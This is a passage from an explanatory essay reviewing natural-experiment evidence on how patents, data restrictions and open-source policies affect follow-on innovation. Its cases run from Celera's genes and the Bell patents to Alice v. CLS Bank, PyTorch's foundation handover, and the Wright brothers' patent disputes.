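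Scientists may also have moved from Celera genes to free ones. If they wrote 100 papers on free genes instead of Celera genes, the gap between two equal-sized groups of genes would grow by 200 papers, with no drop in total research. Williams acknowledges this possibility. If it happened on a large scale, the loss to science was smaller than the gap and came from scientists working on their second choice of gene.

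Restrictions on research mice had a similar effect. The chemical company DuPont once held rights over certain genetically engineered mice. Williams reports that Fiona Murray and colleagues found that when the restrictions ended, citations to papers on these mice rose by 20 to 40 percent compared with papers on unaffected mice. They also found signs that the restrictions had made experiments less diverse. Reversing a 20 to 30 percent fall in research takes a rise of 25 to 43 percent, so the results for genes and mice are close.

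### Patents on genes

Celera used contracts because it had largely failed to obtain patents. Sampat and Williams (2015), in *How Do Patents Affect Follow-On Innovation?*, examined companies that applied for patents on human genes and concluded that, on average, these patents had no important effect on follow-on innovation. They kept this conclusion in the version published in 2019.

A simple comparison of patented and unpatented genes would be misleading, because companies had applied for patents on the genes that looked most promising. Laboratories used 13.6 percent of patented genes in diagnostic tests but only 6.2 percent of unpatented ones, which would suggest that patents helped. But scientists had already published more about the patented genes between 1970 and 1990, before anyone held those patents. With Celera's contracts, selection bias had the opposite effect, making them look more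 harmful than they were.

Sampat and Williams therefore compared genes in successful patent applications with genes in unsuccessful ones. These two groups should be more alike, since a company had thought each gene worth an application. The comparison starts with applications filed on 29 November 2000, because the United States did not publish most failed applications filed before then. Of the 15,524 genes it covers, 4,858 received a patent and 10,666 appeared only in failed applications.

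Before the applications, the two groups had attracted similar numbers of papers and clinical trials, and the numbers remained similar afterwards, when only one group had patents. The estimates rule out a change of more than about 2 percent in either papers or trials on the main measure. The estimates for diagnostic tests are less precise. The reduction there could be as large as 17 percent, which is still smaller than the 20 to 30 percent that Williams found for Celera.

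The genes that received patents might still have had better prospects than the others in ways that earlier papers and trials do not reveal. To deal with this, Sampat and Williams used differences in leniency among patent examiners. A central office sends each application to a group of specialists, where a supervisor assigns it to one examiner. Some supervisors go by the last digit of the application number, and others give the oldest application in a category to the next free examiner. Within a group and year, an applicant's chance of getting a lenient examiner therefore depends little on the invention's quality.

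Sampat and Williams measured each examiner's leniency from decisions on other applications, which did not concern human genes. For the method to work, leniency must have a strong effect on who gets a patent. It did: when an examiner's usual grant rate was 10 percentage points higher, an application was 8.8 points more likely to succeed. The effect of a patent on the chance of a diagnostic test is then

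(T<sub>lenient</sub> − T<sub>strict</sub>) / (G<sub>lenient</sub> − G<sub>strict</sub>),

where T is the share of genes that end up in a test and G is the share of applications that succeed.

Suppose lenient examiners grant 40 percent of applications and strict ones grant 20 percent, and that 11 percent of the genes assigned to lenient examiners end up in tests, compared with 12 percent of those assigned to strict ones. The choice of examiner changes the result for only one application in five, so those applications must account for the whole gap of 1 percentage point. The estimated effect of a patent is therefore −1/0.20, a drop of 5 percentage points in the share of genes used in tests. Dividing by 0.20 also multiplies any chance error by five, so this method needs a lot of data.

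The real results were indeed less precise. They rule out reductions of more than about 9 percent in papers and trials on the main measure, but a fall of up to 42 percent in diagnostic tests remains possible. Lenient examiners may also differ from strict ones in how broad a patent they grant or how long they take, and the method attributes any effect of these differences to the patent itself. Sampat and Williams put more weight on the comparison of accepted and rejected applications and treat the examiner results as support for it.

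Few economists had expected this. Sampat and Williams presented an early version to about 200 economists in 2014, and Digitopoly's *Do patents stifle cumulative innovation?* guessed afterward that all of them would have predicted a reduction of at least 10 percent.

### The assumption behind the Myriad ruling

The US Supreme Court had also expected patents to do harm. Myriad Genetics held patents on two genes, BRCA1 and BRCA2. Certain mutations in these genes greatly increase a woman's risk of breast and ovarian cancer. In June 2013 the Court unanimously struck down some of Myriad's claims. As Sampat and Williams quote the ruling, the justices reasoned that such patents would "inhibit future innovation premised upon them". At the time there was no direct evidence for or against this.

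The later evidence casts doubt on the reasoning as a general claim about gene patents, but it does not settle what happened with Myriad's patents. Myriad applied for its main BRCA1 patent in 1995, five years before the earliest application in the study. An average over thousands of genes, most of which nobody uses in a test, is also weak evidence about two genes with an obvious medical use.

Sampat and Williams's more basic objection to the ruling is that a company that cannot patent a gene may keep its data secret or restrict them by contract, as Celera did. The Court seems to have assumed that an unpatentable gene would be free for everyone. In 2012, after the Court had made many diagnostic methods unpatentable, the law firm Goodwin Procter recommended "a renewed look at trade secret law".

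They also think this explains why Celera's contracts reduced research when patents did not. On this view, open data mattered more than freedom from patents. An applicant for a gene patent had to disclose the exact DNA sequence, which then went into the public databases scientists use every day. Celera's customers could not redistribute its data, so the data stayed out of those databases.

The explanation is plausible and fits the result for mice, where access to research material was also the obstacle. But Sampat and Williams did not test it directly; they inferred it from two studies that differ in other ways, including the years and genes they cover. Every application in the patent study disclosed its sequences, whether or not it succeeded, so the study cannot show what would have happened without disclosure.

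Gene patents may also have done little harm because companies found it easy to license them, or because researchers seldom needed a licence. A patent office official wrote in 1998 that a gene patent covered every use of the gene, but some lawyers read the patents much more narrowly, and courts ruled on very few of them. In 2001 the New York Times reported that the drug company Bristol Myers had abandoned research on more than 50 cancer-related proteins because others held patents on the genes. The article was about a deal that gave Bristol Myers a method for working on such proteins without infringing the patents, so the research could go ahead, but many people took the report as proof that patents blocked research.

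Gene patents may also be unusual. Sampat and Williams note that the patent office had stricter disclosure rules for DNA sequences than for most inventions. Applicants for other kinds of patents have good reason to reveal as little as they can, and their lawyers often write patents that engineers struggle to understand.

### When courts cancel a patent

Economic theory does not predict whether a patent will block later inventions. A simplified version of the model in *Patents and Cumulative Innovation* (Galasso and Schankerman, 2015) shows why. Suppose either of two companies could build a new product on an earlier invention. Development costs $60 million, and the product will be worth either $100 million or $80 million to whoever wins the patent on it. If both develop it, each has an even chance of winning, so on average both lose money.

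If nobody has a patent on the earlier invention, each company hesitates in case the other goes ahead. In the model, each invests with probability

p = 2(V − S)/V,

where V is the value of the product and S the cost of developing it. At this probability, a company expects to gain nothing by investing and to lose nothing by staying out. It comes to 80 percent for the more valuable product and 50 percent for the other. At least one company therefore develops the first with probability 1 − 0.2<sup>2</sup>, or 96 percent, and the second with probability 1 − 0.5<sup>2</sup>, or 75 percent.

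Now suppose someone does hold a patent on the earlier invention. The holder licenses only one company, so neither has to fear a race. But the holder does not know what the product will be worth. The company would accept a fee of $20 million in either case, but a fee of $40 million only if the product is worth $100 million.

| Chance that the product is worth $100 million | Fee that earns the patent holder more on average | Chance of development with the patent | Chance without it |
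|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | $20 million | 100% | 83% |
| 60% | $40 million | 60% | 88% |

The same patent helps in the first row but does harm in the second because the holder gambles on a high fee. Whether patents block follow-on innovation therefore depends on how well the two sides can bargain, and we can learn how often bargaining fails only from evidence.

Galasso and Schankerman found such evidence at the US Court of Appeals for the Federal Circuit, which hears appeals in patent cases. A computer randomly assigns three judges to each case, and some judges are more likely than others to invalidate a patent. This creates the same kind of chance variation as having lenient and strict examiners. Applicants must still cite a relevant patent after a court invalidates it, so citations can be used to measure follow-on innovation before and after the ruling.

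Cancelling a patent increased later citations to it by about 50 percent on average. The increase began only after two years, so it probably came from new research rather than publicity about the case. For most patents, though, the effect was indistinguishable from zero. Citations increased in computers and communications, electronics, and medical instruments, but not in drugs, chemicals or mechanical inventions. In the first three fields, a product often needs many components whose patents belong to different companies. Galasso and Schankerman also had data on new products for drugs and medical instruments, and these matched the citation results, with an increase for medical instruments but not for drugs.

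The whole effect came from small companies building on patents that large companies had owned. Removing a patent owned by a small or medium-sized company made no clear difference. This suggests that bargaining fails mainly between large owners and small newcomers.

The 50 percent figure applies to an unusual set of patents, because few disputes reach an appeal court and those that do tend to involve valuable inventions. In 2006, for example, the court cancelled one of Pfizer's key patents on Lipitor, then the world's best-selling drug.

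*Patents, Freedom to Operate, and Follow-on Innovation* (Gaessler, Harhoff and colleagues, 2025) studied a wider range of patents and found a smaller effect. Among new patents challenged at the European Patent Office, cancelling a patent increased citations by 16 percent on average, with the largest effects for inventions of low and high value. The study took its chance variation from staff shortages at the office, according to an earlier version, *Bargaining Failure and Freedom to Operate* (Gaessler, Harhoff and Sorg, 2019).

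Gaessler and colleagues think that bargaining fails for different reasons depending on the invention's value. Negotiating a licence for a minor invention can cost more than the licence is worth, while the owner of a valuable one may refuse to license it to competitors at any price they would pay. If this is right, simpler licensing procedures would help mainly with minor inventions and would do little where an owner wants to keep rivals out.

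### Bell's patents after 1956

Court cases concern one patent at a time, but the 1956 antitrust settlement with the Bell telephone companies freed 7,820 at once, or 1.3 percent of all US patents then in force. It let almost any company use these Bell patents without paying royalties, which had been 1 to 6 percent of a product's sales price. The settlement also kept AT&T from selling Unix as an ordinary product.

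In *How Antitrust Enforcement Can Spur Innovation*, Watzinger, Fackler and colleagues (2017) measured the effect by matching each Bell patent with other companies' patents that came out in the same year, belonged to the same technical class and had received the same number of citations before 1949, when the government sued. They found matches for 4,533 Bell patents. The two groups might still differ in other ways, so they also checked that both received about the same number of citations from 1949 to 1954. They then compared the change in each group, as Williams had done for genes.

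| Citations by other companies, per patent per year | 1949–1954 | 1955–1960 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matched patents | 0.183 | 0.119 | −0.064 |
| Bell patents | 0.179 | 0.135 | −0.044 |

Citations to Bell's patents fell by a quarter after free licensing, but citations to the matched patents fell even more. Inventors cite most patents less as they age, so Bell's decline alone would wrongly suggest that licensing reduced the patents' use. If citations to Bell's patents had declined by the same amount as those to the matched patents, they would have fallen to 0.115 a year. They were 0.020 higher, an increase of 17 percent. The increase began in 1955, the year before the settlement. Bell had offered the government in 1954 to license all its patents for reasonable royalties, so other companies could have known that compulsory licensing was coming.

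The estimate would be too high if the government chose these patents because it expected many inventions to follow from them. This is unlikely for the 58 percent of Bell's patents that had their main use outside telecommunications, since the case was about telephone equipment and those patents became free only because Bell owned them. Watzinger and colleagues also looked at four companies, including General Electric and Westinghouse, that already had agreements to share patents with Bell and so gained nothing from the settlement. Their citations of Bell's patents did not increase, as they probably would have if Bell's technology had simply become more fashionable.

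Citations by individual inventors and small new companies rose by 32 percent, while those by everyone else rose by 6 percent. Like the court cases, this suggests that patents held by a large company hinder small companies most.

Within telecommunications, follow-on innovation did not increase. Bell's local telephone companies still bought their equipment from Western Electric, Bell's own manufacturer, and refused to connect telephones made by anyone else. A rival could now use Bell's inventions for free but had almost no one to sell to. Watzinger, Fackler and colleagues (2020) also report, in the published version, a lasting increase only outside telecommunications. Free access to patents was therefore not enough to increase follow-on innovation where one company controlled the product market, a condition that an advocate of openness could easily leave out.

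Watzinger and colleagues also estimated that the extra inventions were worth up to $5.7 billion. They call this an upper limit because it assumes that nobody would have made those inventions without free access to the Bell patents. The 17 percent estimate does not depend on this necessity claim.

The evidence on longer-term effects is weaker. In the five years after the settlement, companies other than Bell filed about 25 percent more patents in narrow fields containing a freed Bell patent than would have been expected from similar fields without one. But these fields had begun to pull ahead in 1953, before Bell made its 1954 offer, so at least part of their growth may have had another cause.

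The 17 percent is in line with some earlier research on biotechnology and chemicals, including a study of compulsory licensing by Petra Moser and Alessandra Voena. Watzinger and colleagues put the effects in that research at about 10 to 20 percent.

### The inventions that came first

All these studies examine what others did with an invention or a body of data that already existed. They mostly leave out whether anyone would have produced it without the prospect of exclusive rights. Galasso and Schankerman warn that cancelling a patent differs from never granting one, because the owner has already done the research and may have used the patent to attract investors.

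Bell is a partial exception, since Watzinger and colleagues checked whether it cut back. It built slightly less on its own patents, but the drop was too small to cancel the gains elsewhere, and its research spending kept pace with its revenue. This may not hold for other companies, because Bell was a monopoly whose profits the government regulated, and it could still charge reasonable royalties on new patents. Bell seems to have cared about those royalties. From early 1955 its pending patents took longer to be granted, as we would expect if it was trying to delay them past the cut-off date for free licensing.

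We can calculate how large a loss of original inventions would cancel the gain from freeing them. If freeing each invention raises follow-on work by a fraction g, but the number of original inventions falls by a fraction d, total follow-on work increases only if

(1 + g)(1 − d) > 1, which means d < g/(1 + g).

| Evidence | Rise in follow-on work | Fall in original inventions that would cancel it |
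|---|---|---|
| European patent challenges | 16% | 14% |
| Bell patents | 17% | 15% |
| Engineered mice | 20–40% | 17–29% |
| US appeal court cases | 50% | 33% |

The calculation treats all inventions as equally fruitful and ignores the value of the original inventions. Including that value would make the tolerable fall even smaller.

The drug companies in Mansfield's survey said they would not have developed 60 percent of their inventions without patents. If that were true, follow-on work on the remaining drugs would have to rise by 150 percent to make up the loss, and Galasso and Schankerman found no rise when drug patents were cancelled. Even if the companies exaggerated a great deal, the case for patents looks much stronger for drugs than for office equipment, which Mansfield's firms said they would have developed anyway, or for computers, where cancelling patents led to more follow-on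 work. This evidence makes it hard to defend a single patent policy for every industry.

The studies also measure small changes within a system that otherwise stayed the same. When Celera restricted 1,682 genes, scientists could still work on 26,200 others, so we cannot conclude that research would have fallen by 20 to 30 percent if Celera had controlled the whole genome. The fall might have been smaller, because part of the measured gap may come from research moving to free genes, which could not have happened if every gene were restricted. It might also have been much larger if projects needed several genes at once. If each restricted gene independently stopped a quarter of the projects that needed it, only 24 percent of projects that needed five such genes would survive.

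## What natural experiments in software found

In 1991 Bill Gates, then head of Microsoft, made a counterfactual claim about software that later events partly tested. He wrote in an internal memo that if people had understood how patents would be granted, and had patented most of the ideas then in use when they first thought of them, "the industry would be at a complete standstill today". Gates counted this among the challenges that few people recognized, according to the extract in C4SIF's *Bill Gates 1991 comments on patents* (2011). A court later published the memo during an unrelated trial, according to End Software Patents' *Bill Gates on software patents*.

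Gates expected some large company to patent an obvious technique. If that company needed none of Microsoft's patents, he wrote, it could take as much of Microsoft's profits as it liked for the patent's 17-year term. His solution was to exchange patents with large companies and to patent as much as possible. This weakens his claim about the past, because companies that had patented the early ideas could have made the same exchanges. The 17-year term also weakens it, since any patent granted before 1974 would have expired by the time he wrote.

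### Why growth does not rule out a slowdown

Gates was right that software patents would multiply. The US patent office resisted them through the 1970s, but in 1981 the Supreme Court ordered it to grant one on a rubber-curing process that used a computer program, and in 1995 the office issued guidelines that allowed patents on most software. Lerner and Zhu (2005), in *What is the Impact of Software Patent Shifts?*, counted 76,920 software patents granted between 1976 and 2000. Acikalin, Caskurlu and colleagues (2022), in *Intellectual Property Protection Lost and Competition*, report that the office granted 31,249 patents in 2013 alone in 20 technical fields that include much of software, up from 21,404 in 2011.

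The software industry kept growing after patents became common. The legal scholar Robert Merges concluded that whatever patents had done to the industry, "they have not killed it". End Software Patents quotes this line in its *Resources for economists*, even though the group campaigns against such patents. The industry's growth refutes the general claim that software cannot advance once patents are common. It is weaker evidence against Gates's literal claim, which was about the industry's founding ideas, because many of those, such as the spreadsheet, stayed free of patents.

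Rapid growth is also weak evidence that patents didn't slow the industry. Suppose software output grew by 10 percent a year with patents and would have grown by 12 percent without them. After 20 years, output would be 6.7 times its original size instead of 9.6 times. That is 30 percent less than it would have been without patents, but the record would show only rapid growth.

Comparing the years before and after software patents spread does not help much either. Hall and MacGarvie (2009) point out that their most important expansion came in 1994 and 1995, just as the internet took off. Economists have therefore looked for court rulings that affected some software companies more than others.

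### Lotus v. Borland

The first such ruling concerned copyright. Copyright protects the way an author expresses an idea, whereas a patent protects a useful procedure or machine. Lotus, which made the spreadsheet program 1-2-3, sued its rival Borland for copying the program's menu commands. A district court sided with Lotus in 1992. An appeals court reversed that in March 1995, and in January 1996 the Supreme Court split evenly, which let the reversal stand. Software companies could no longer count on copyright to protect their interfaces.

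Lerner and Zhu studied 15,207 software companies, most of them private. To find out which ones the ruling affected, they looked for product lines in which listed companies' share prices had moved sharply, up or down, around the three decisions. They treated every company in those product lines as exposed. Starting in 1995–96, the exposed companies increased their patent applications more than the others.

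When copyright weakened, companies protected their interfaces with patents instead, much as Celera had turned to contracts. Lerner and Zhu found little sign that this shift did harm. The exposed companies mostly grew as fast as the others, apart from slower sales growth in 1996 and slower hiring in 1998, which Lerner and Zhu could not readily explain. Companies that filed more patents, apparently because of the ruling, also expanded their sales and product lines faster.

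That last result does not show that patents caused the growth. The ruling also allowed companies to copy each other's menus, which could have raised sales directly. The harm Gates feared comes from other people's patents, and if an exposed company's new patents held back the companies in the comparison group, the exposed company would look successful by contrast. Lerner and Zhu warn that their division of companies was crude, that the internet may have affected the two groups differently, and that problems from overlapping patents may take longer to appear.

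### Alice v. CLS Bank

In 2014 the Supreme Court directly weakened software patents by ruling in *Alice Corp. v. CLS Bank* that carrying out an abstract idea on a computer is not enough to make the idea patentable. The outcome had been hard to predict, since the ten appeals court judges had split five to five on some of Alice's claims.

Nobody could be sure which existing patents would survive a challenge, so Acikalin and colleagues used a language model to estimate each patent's risk from its similarity to applications that the patent office had rejected because of Alice. They added up the value of each company's threatened patents and divided the total by the company's sales. They compared 2011–2013 with 2015–2017 for 1,035 affected companies and 2,409 competitors, all publicly traded. "Large" and "small" in the table mean above or below the median assets of a company's close competitors.

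| Outcome after Alice | Large companies | Small companies |
|---|---|---|
| Patenting | Down 9.4% | Down 13.4% |
| Research spending relative to sales | No significant change | Up 76.7% |
| Operating margin | No significant change | Down 27.5 percentage points |
| Market value relative to assets | No significant change | Down 12% |
| Mentions of non-disclosure agreements in annual reports | No significant change | Up 45.6% |
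| Patent lawsuits against the company | Fewer | No clear change |

The percentages are the effects of a one-standard-deviation rise in exposure. About half the sample had almost no exposure, so the typical company experienced much smaller effects. The apparent rise in research may also be partly due to weak sales, because research is measured as spending divided by sales.

Large companies' sales growth rose by 1.3 percentage points. Acikalin and colleagues think large companies could defend their markets without patents, while small ones lost their main protection against imitators. Alice weakened small companies' own patents as well as those of large ones. In the appeal court and Bell cases, small companies gained access to large companies' patents, which may explain why small companies benefited most there when patents lost their force.

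Lemley and Samantha Zyontz found a similar pattern among patents challenged in court. Individual inventors and the companies they had started were the most likely to lose their patents, according to IPWatchdog's *Study Suggests Individuals and Startups More Likely to Face Invalidity Under Alice* (2020). "Patent trolls", which make money by suing over patents rather than selling products, were less likely to lose theirs.

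The listed companies in the table had all survived long enough to join the stock market, but newcomers might have gained from Alice. Acikalin and colleagues found that venture capital for start-ups similar to the small exposed companies roughly doubled relative to those companies' sales. However, Jurek (2023), in *Essay on Innovation and Finance*, found that Alice had no effect on the entry of new firms and that large exposed firms created fewer jobs. Venture capital could have risen without more firms entering if investors put more money into about the same number of start-ups.

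### France's rule on public purchasing

Governments can also encourage open code by using it. In September 2012 the French prime minister, Jean-Marc Ayrault, signed a circular telling government departments to consider free and open-source software whenever they bought new programs or substantially revised old ones. The aim was to save money, not to make French programmers write more open code.

*Government Technology Policy, Social Value, and National Competitiveness* (Nagle, 2019) used the circular as a natural experiment. It compared commits, which are recorded changes to code, on GitHub, the largest website for open-source projects, between France and 20 other countries in both the European Union and the OECD from 2009 to 2016. By its lowest estimate, the circular led to 599,000 extra commits a year and 883 first-time contributors. Nagle estimated that replacing the extra code would cost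 nearly $20 million a year, assuming one line per commit and using the same cost model as the $8.8 trillion estimate.

He also estimated the effects on the French economy.

| Outcome | Estimated effect per year | Size relative to 2012 |
|---|---|---|
| New information technology (IT) start-ups | 23 to 42 more | 9–18% |
| People employed in IT | 42,384 to 90,066 more | 6.6–14% |
| Software patents sought in the United States | 14 to 42 fewer | 5–16% |

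The employment figures are hard to believe. Nagle multiplied the 883 new contributors by an estimated effect per contributor, which implies that each first-time contributor led to between 48 and 102 new IT jobs. He admits that this may seem very high but replies that GitHub captures only a fraction of new contributors. It seems more likely that the number of new contributors was a sign of a growing technology sector than the cause of its growth. Nagle made a similar calculation for the share of French business sites using open-source software and got a rise of 0.6 to 5.4 percentage points a year, but he found no significant rise when he compared France directly with the other countries.

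The estimate for commits is more credible, but it is in absolute numbers, which can mislead when commits are growing everywhere. Suppose they grew fivefold in every country. A country that started with 20,000 a month would gain 80,000, and one that started with 10,000 would gain 40,000. The difference of 40,000 would look like an effect of the circular even if it had none. France was already one of the heaviest contributors, so its estimate could easily be inflated in this way. Nagle therefore also built a "synthetic France", a weighted mix of other countries that had almost exactly as many monthly commits as France before the circular. After the circular, the real France had more commits than the synthetic one in most months.

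All of this assumes nothing else changed in France at the time. Nagle tested the assumption by comparing France with Italy, which passed a similar law in August 2012 that officials largely ignored. Italian commits did not rise measurably, so a trend shared by both countries is unlikely to explain the French increase.

The Italian test cannot rule out the effects of changes that happened only in France. The government set up a public investment bank, Bpifrance, at the end of 2012 and began La French Tech, a campaign to promote start-ups, in late 2013. A large free programming school called 42 also opened in Paris in 2013. Each of these could have increased the number of start-ups or programmers without the circular. To illustrate how the circular might have created jobs, Nagle describes Frédéric Bardeau, who joined GitHub in March 2013 and founded a company offering free programming courses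 a month later. But Bardeau may equally have been part of a wider French enthusiasm for teaching people to code.

The European Commission has described open-source purchasing policies in two of the comparison countries, Spain and the United Kingdom. If these policies had an effect during the same years, Nagle's comparison would understate what the French circular achieved.

A broader study suggests the start-up estimate is at least not wildly off. In *Open Source Software and Global Entrepreneurship*, Nagle and Greenstein (2020) compared many countries and estimated that 1 percent more commits leads to 0.1 to 0.5 percent more technology ventures. At that rate, 9 percent more start-ups would require 18 to 90 percent more commits. But the two studies are not independent, because Nagle worked on both and both rely on GitHub.

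### PyTorch and the difference between open code and open control

Open code can still have an owner who decides what goes into it. Meta released PyTorch, a widely used toolkit for building AI models, as open code in 2017 but kept control of the project. In September 2022 it handed the project to a new foundation under the Linux Foundation, whose board gave several companies votes. The handover changed only who controlled the project. The licence stayed the same, so anyone could use and modify PyTorch before and after.

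In *Igniting Innovation*, Yue and Nagle (2025) followed 4,138 contributors to PyTorch from April 2020 to September 2023. The table, calculated from their regression results, shows the share of each group that made at least one commit in an average month. The middle column covers the months when Meta was privately discussing the change with a few other companies.

| Contributor's employer | Before April 2022 | April–September 2022 | From October 2022 |
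|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | 12.1% | 15.8% | 12.4% |
| Chip makers | 9.9% | 18.0% | 20.2% |
| Other companies | 12.0% | 12.1% | 10.7% |
| No known company | 3.6% | 4.2% | 4.4% |

Chip makers' employees became about twice as active. Yue and Nagle report an increase of 47.1 percent, mainly because they divided by the level after the change instead of the level before it. For the same reason, their figure of 25.7 percent for all outside companies combined should be about 35 percent. After the handover, the increase was statistically significant for chip makers but not for outside companies as a whole.

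Yue and Nagle think chip makers had feared becoming dependent on Meta. A chip maker has to write a lot of code to make PyTorch run well on its chips, and that work would be wasted if Meta later dropped support for them. Companies that only used PyTorch in their own products faced less risk. Nvidia was the only chip maker whose contributions fell, and its chips were so popular that Meta could hardly have stopped supporting them.

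Most of the increase in chip makers' activity on PyTorch came before OpenAI released ChatGPT, two months after the handover, so the boom that followed can't explain most of it. Yue and Nagle also checked TensorFlow, Google's rival toolkit, where chip makers did not become more active relative to other companies.

The net gain for PyTorch was very small, because Meta's employees became less active after the handover. We can't tell whether Meta cut back because it had given up control, or gave up control because it already planned to cut back. Nagle's research group receives money from the Linux Foundation, which took over PyTorch. Yue and Nagle say the foundation had no role in the study, and a sponsor would have wanted a larger gain.

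A company that publishes its code may therefore still discourage some of the outside contributors it hopes to attract. Advocates who cite PyTorch as a success of openness should say whether they mean its licence, which was open for years under Meta's control, or the later change in who made decisions.

### Released model weights

The evidence on model weights is much thinner. Habibi (2025), in *Open Sourcing GPTs*, linked research papers to their authors' GitHub accounts and found that language-model researchers became significantly more active after Meta released the language model LLaMA in February 2023. But ChatGPT had come out less than three months before LLaMA, and OpenAI released GPT-4 a few weeks after it. Researchers in the field would probably have become more active even if Meta had not released LLaMA.

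Selection bias affects comparisons of open and closed models, as another of Habibi's results shows. When a new model scored 10 points higher than the best existing open model on a 100-point test, its developer was 10 to 11 percentage points less likely to release it openly. So if closed models attract more users or investment, this may be because they are better.

*Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025) compares how US government bond yields moved around releases of open and closed AI models. The patterns differed, although the underlying technology is similar. These movements reflect the effect of the releases only if companies chose the dates for reasons unrelated to anything else that moves bond markets. Even then, the licence might not explain the difference, because closed models tend to be more advanced and Chinese companies release their weights more often than American ones.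 Bond yields also reflect what investors expect, not what anyone has built with the weights.

Neither study has a comparison as clean as the one Williams made between Celera genes that became free in different years. A similar test for AI would need models of equal quality whose weights became public at different times more or less by chance.

### Counting open and closed work

Most of these studies measure innovation by counting something publicly visible. GitHub shows every commit to a public project, but a company's private code leaves no public record. Suppose 20 of a company's 100 programmers work on public code. If a new policy persuades the company to publish the work of ten more, its public commits rise by half, even though its programmers are writing no more code than before. This may account for some of the French increase, and for some of the chip makers' new activity on PyTorch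 if they had previously kept their changes private.

Patent counts have a different bias. Patenting fell after Alice, but small companies spent more on research relative to sales and mentioned non-disclosure agreements more often, so companies probably kept some inventions secret instead of patenting them. After Lotus v. Borland, companies filed more patents, partly to replace the copyright protection they had lost. The number of patents doesn't measure how much people invented in either case. Patent citations have the same weakness, because a programmer who builds on a patented idea and publishes the result as free code usually cites nothing.

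Even among open projects, counts can mislead. Brown, Osborne and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Software Innovation with Open Source Software Development Data*, note that a single commit may be only a few lines long, far less than a patent requires. They instead counted how many other projects came to depend on each new release of a software package. Across about 350,000 releases, the complexity of the changes had almost no relation to how widely other programmers adopted the release. Adoption was more closely related to the version number, which developers choose themselves.

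Download counts are also a poor way to compare AI models. Someone who downloads an open-weight model may never run it, or may use that one copy to serve a million customers. People who use a closed model over the internet don't download it.

Lerner and Zhu, like Acikalin and colleagues, used sales and company values, which cover both open and closed products. But these measures have the opposite bias, because a free program that replaces an expensive one reduces the industry's sales even if the program's users are better off.

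## Famous claims that later research overturned or disputes

People who argue about technology policy in public usually tell stories about famous inventions rather than cite data such as patent citations or commit counts. Researchers who checked the records have found problems with several of the best-known stories. Opponents of strong patents cite the Wright brothers and James Watt, supporters of university patents cite 28,000 neglected government inventions, and defenders of secrecy cite Germany's failure to build a nuclear reactor.

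### The Wright brothers' patent

The Wrights flew in December 1903 and in 1906 received a patent on their method of control, which balanced an aircraft by twisting its wings. Glenn Curtiss, another aircraft maker, used hinged flaps instead. The Wrights argued that their patent covered flaps too and sued him in 1909. The dispute lasted until 1917, when the United States entered the First World War and the government pressed manufacturers to pool their patents.

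In the usual version of the story, told by the historian Sean Trainor in TIME's *The Wright Brothers* (2015), the lawsuits stunted the industry so badly that in 1917 the government could not find one American aircraft fit for military service, and Franklin Roosevelt, then at the Navy Department, had to strong-arm the companies into the patent pool. Trainor compares the Wrights to modern patent trolls. *The Anti-Commons Revisited* (Barnett 2016) lists others who used the story, including a senior antitrust official in 1997, a National Research Council report on the patent system in 2004, and Lemley. A New Yorker columnist treated Congress's action as necessary, writing that without it "we might still be flying around in blimps". The economists Michele Boldrin and David Levine wrote that the Wrights had blocked innovation for nearly 20 years, although only 11 years passed between the patent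 and the pool.

John Howells and Ron Katznelson, who had also disputed Lemley's list of simultaneous inventions, reject almost all of this. In *The myth of the early aviation patent hold-up* (2015), they argue that patents did not stop anyone from making aircraft. On their account, government officials made up the blockage so that Congress would let them seize the patents, then used the threat of seizure to get cheap licences. The government had a motive, since it was about to buy thousands of aircraft. In December 1916 Wright-Martin, which then owned the Wright patent, had asked manufacturers for 5 percent of their sales and at least $10,000 a year. Officials countered with 1.25 percent, according to *The Wright/Smithsonian Controversy*. The pool initially charged $200 per aircraft, of which $135 went to Wright-Martin.

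Barnett checked nearly all of the pair's primary sources and largely agreed with them. A court ordered Curtiss to stop manufacturing in January 1910, but an appeals court lifted the order within months. When the Wright company won a permanent order in 1914, Curtiss changed a feature of his design that the case had not covered and carried on. *How the US government invented and exploited the “patent troll” hold-up myth*, the pair's summary published by Oxford University Press, therefore overstates the case in saying that the Wrights never obtained an order against his manufacturing. He did keep manufacturing, though, and sold the US military 232 aircraft between 1909 and 1917, compared with the Wright company's 26.

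Barnett also cites a "steady flow" of new manufacturers, but his numbers show entry falling by 70 percent in three years, from at least 64 firms in 1911 to 43 in 1912, 29 in 1913 and 19 in 1914. This fall is not clear evidence for the old story, because it began in 1912, when no order against Curtiss was in force, and aircraft makers had other troubles, including frequent crashes and few customers.

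A shortage of customers best explains why the United States fell behind Europe in aviation. Conversable Economist's *After the Wright Brothers Why Did US Mostly Lose the Airplane Market* (2015) quotes the historian Tom Crouch on a congressional study of what governments spent on aviation from 1908 to 1913. Germany spent $28 million and the United States $435,000, which put it thirteenth in the world, behind Chile and Greece. American output then rose and fell with military orders. It exceeded 14,000 aircraft in 1918 but fell to 263 in 1922, although the patent dispute was long over.

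Matt Levy, patent counsel at the Computer & Communications Industry Association, replied in Patent Progress' *Yes, The Aviation Industry Was Nearly Derailed by the Wright Brothers’ Patent* (2015). He cited a New York Times report of the $10,000 demand, which warned that many manufacturers might have to close, and a newspaper that called American aviation "dormant" in 1914 because everyone in the industry was afraid to move. The $10,000 demand came less than four months before the country entered the war, so it cannot explain a gap that was already enormous in 1913. The 1914 complaint is better evidence, although the people complaining were often the ones who would have had to pay. Counts of aircraft and companies cannot refute it, because they omit the companies that nobody dared to start.

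Both sides had an interest in current law. Levy's association represents computer and internet companies, which are frequent targets of patent suits, and he was writing as Congress prepared to consider patent reform again. Howells and Katznelson presented their history as a warning against the campaign over patent trolls, and the Innovation Alliance, a coalition that favors strong patents, republished their 2014 summary. Howells and Katznelson also suggest that the pool may have depressed innovation, because patenting declined and sales hardly grew in the following decade. They call this a hypothesis, and it has the same weakness as the story they attack, since the end of the war would have slowed patenting and sales anyway.

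So the evidence does not support the claim that patents crippled American aviation, though they may have held it back somewhat. The threat of a suit may have kept some people out of the business, and the Wrights spent years on litigation while their aircraft became obsolete.

### Watt's steam engine

James Watt's separate condenser greatly reduced the coal that a steam engine burned. He patented it in 1769, and in 1775 Parliament extended the patent to 1800. Boldrin and Levine open their case against patents in *Against Intellectual Monopoly* with Watt. They write that Britain added about 750 horsepower of steam engines a year under his patent, compared with more than 4,000 a year in the 30 years afterwards. Fuel efficiency changed little before 1800 but rose fivefold between 1810 and 1835. They also argue that Watt used the patent to block the high-pressure engine, which later drove trains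 and steamboats. An earlier draft, *Case Against Intellectual Monopoly*, put the delay to the Industrial Revolution at "a decade or two".

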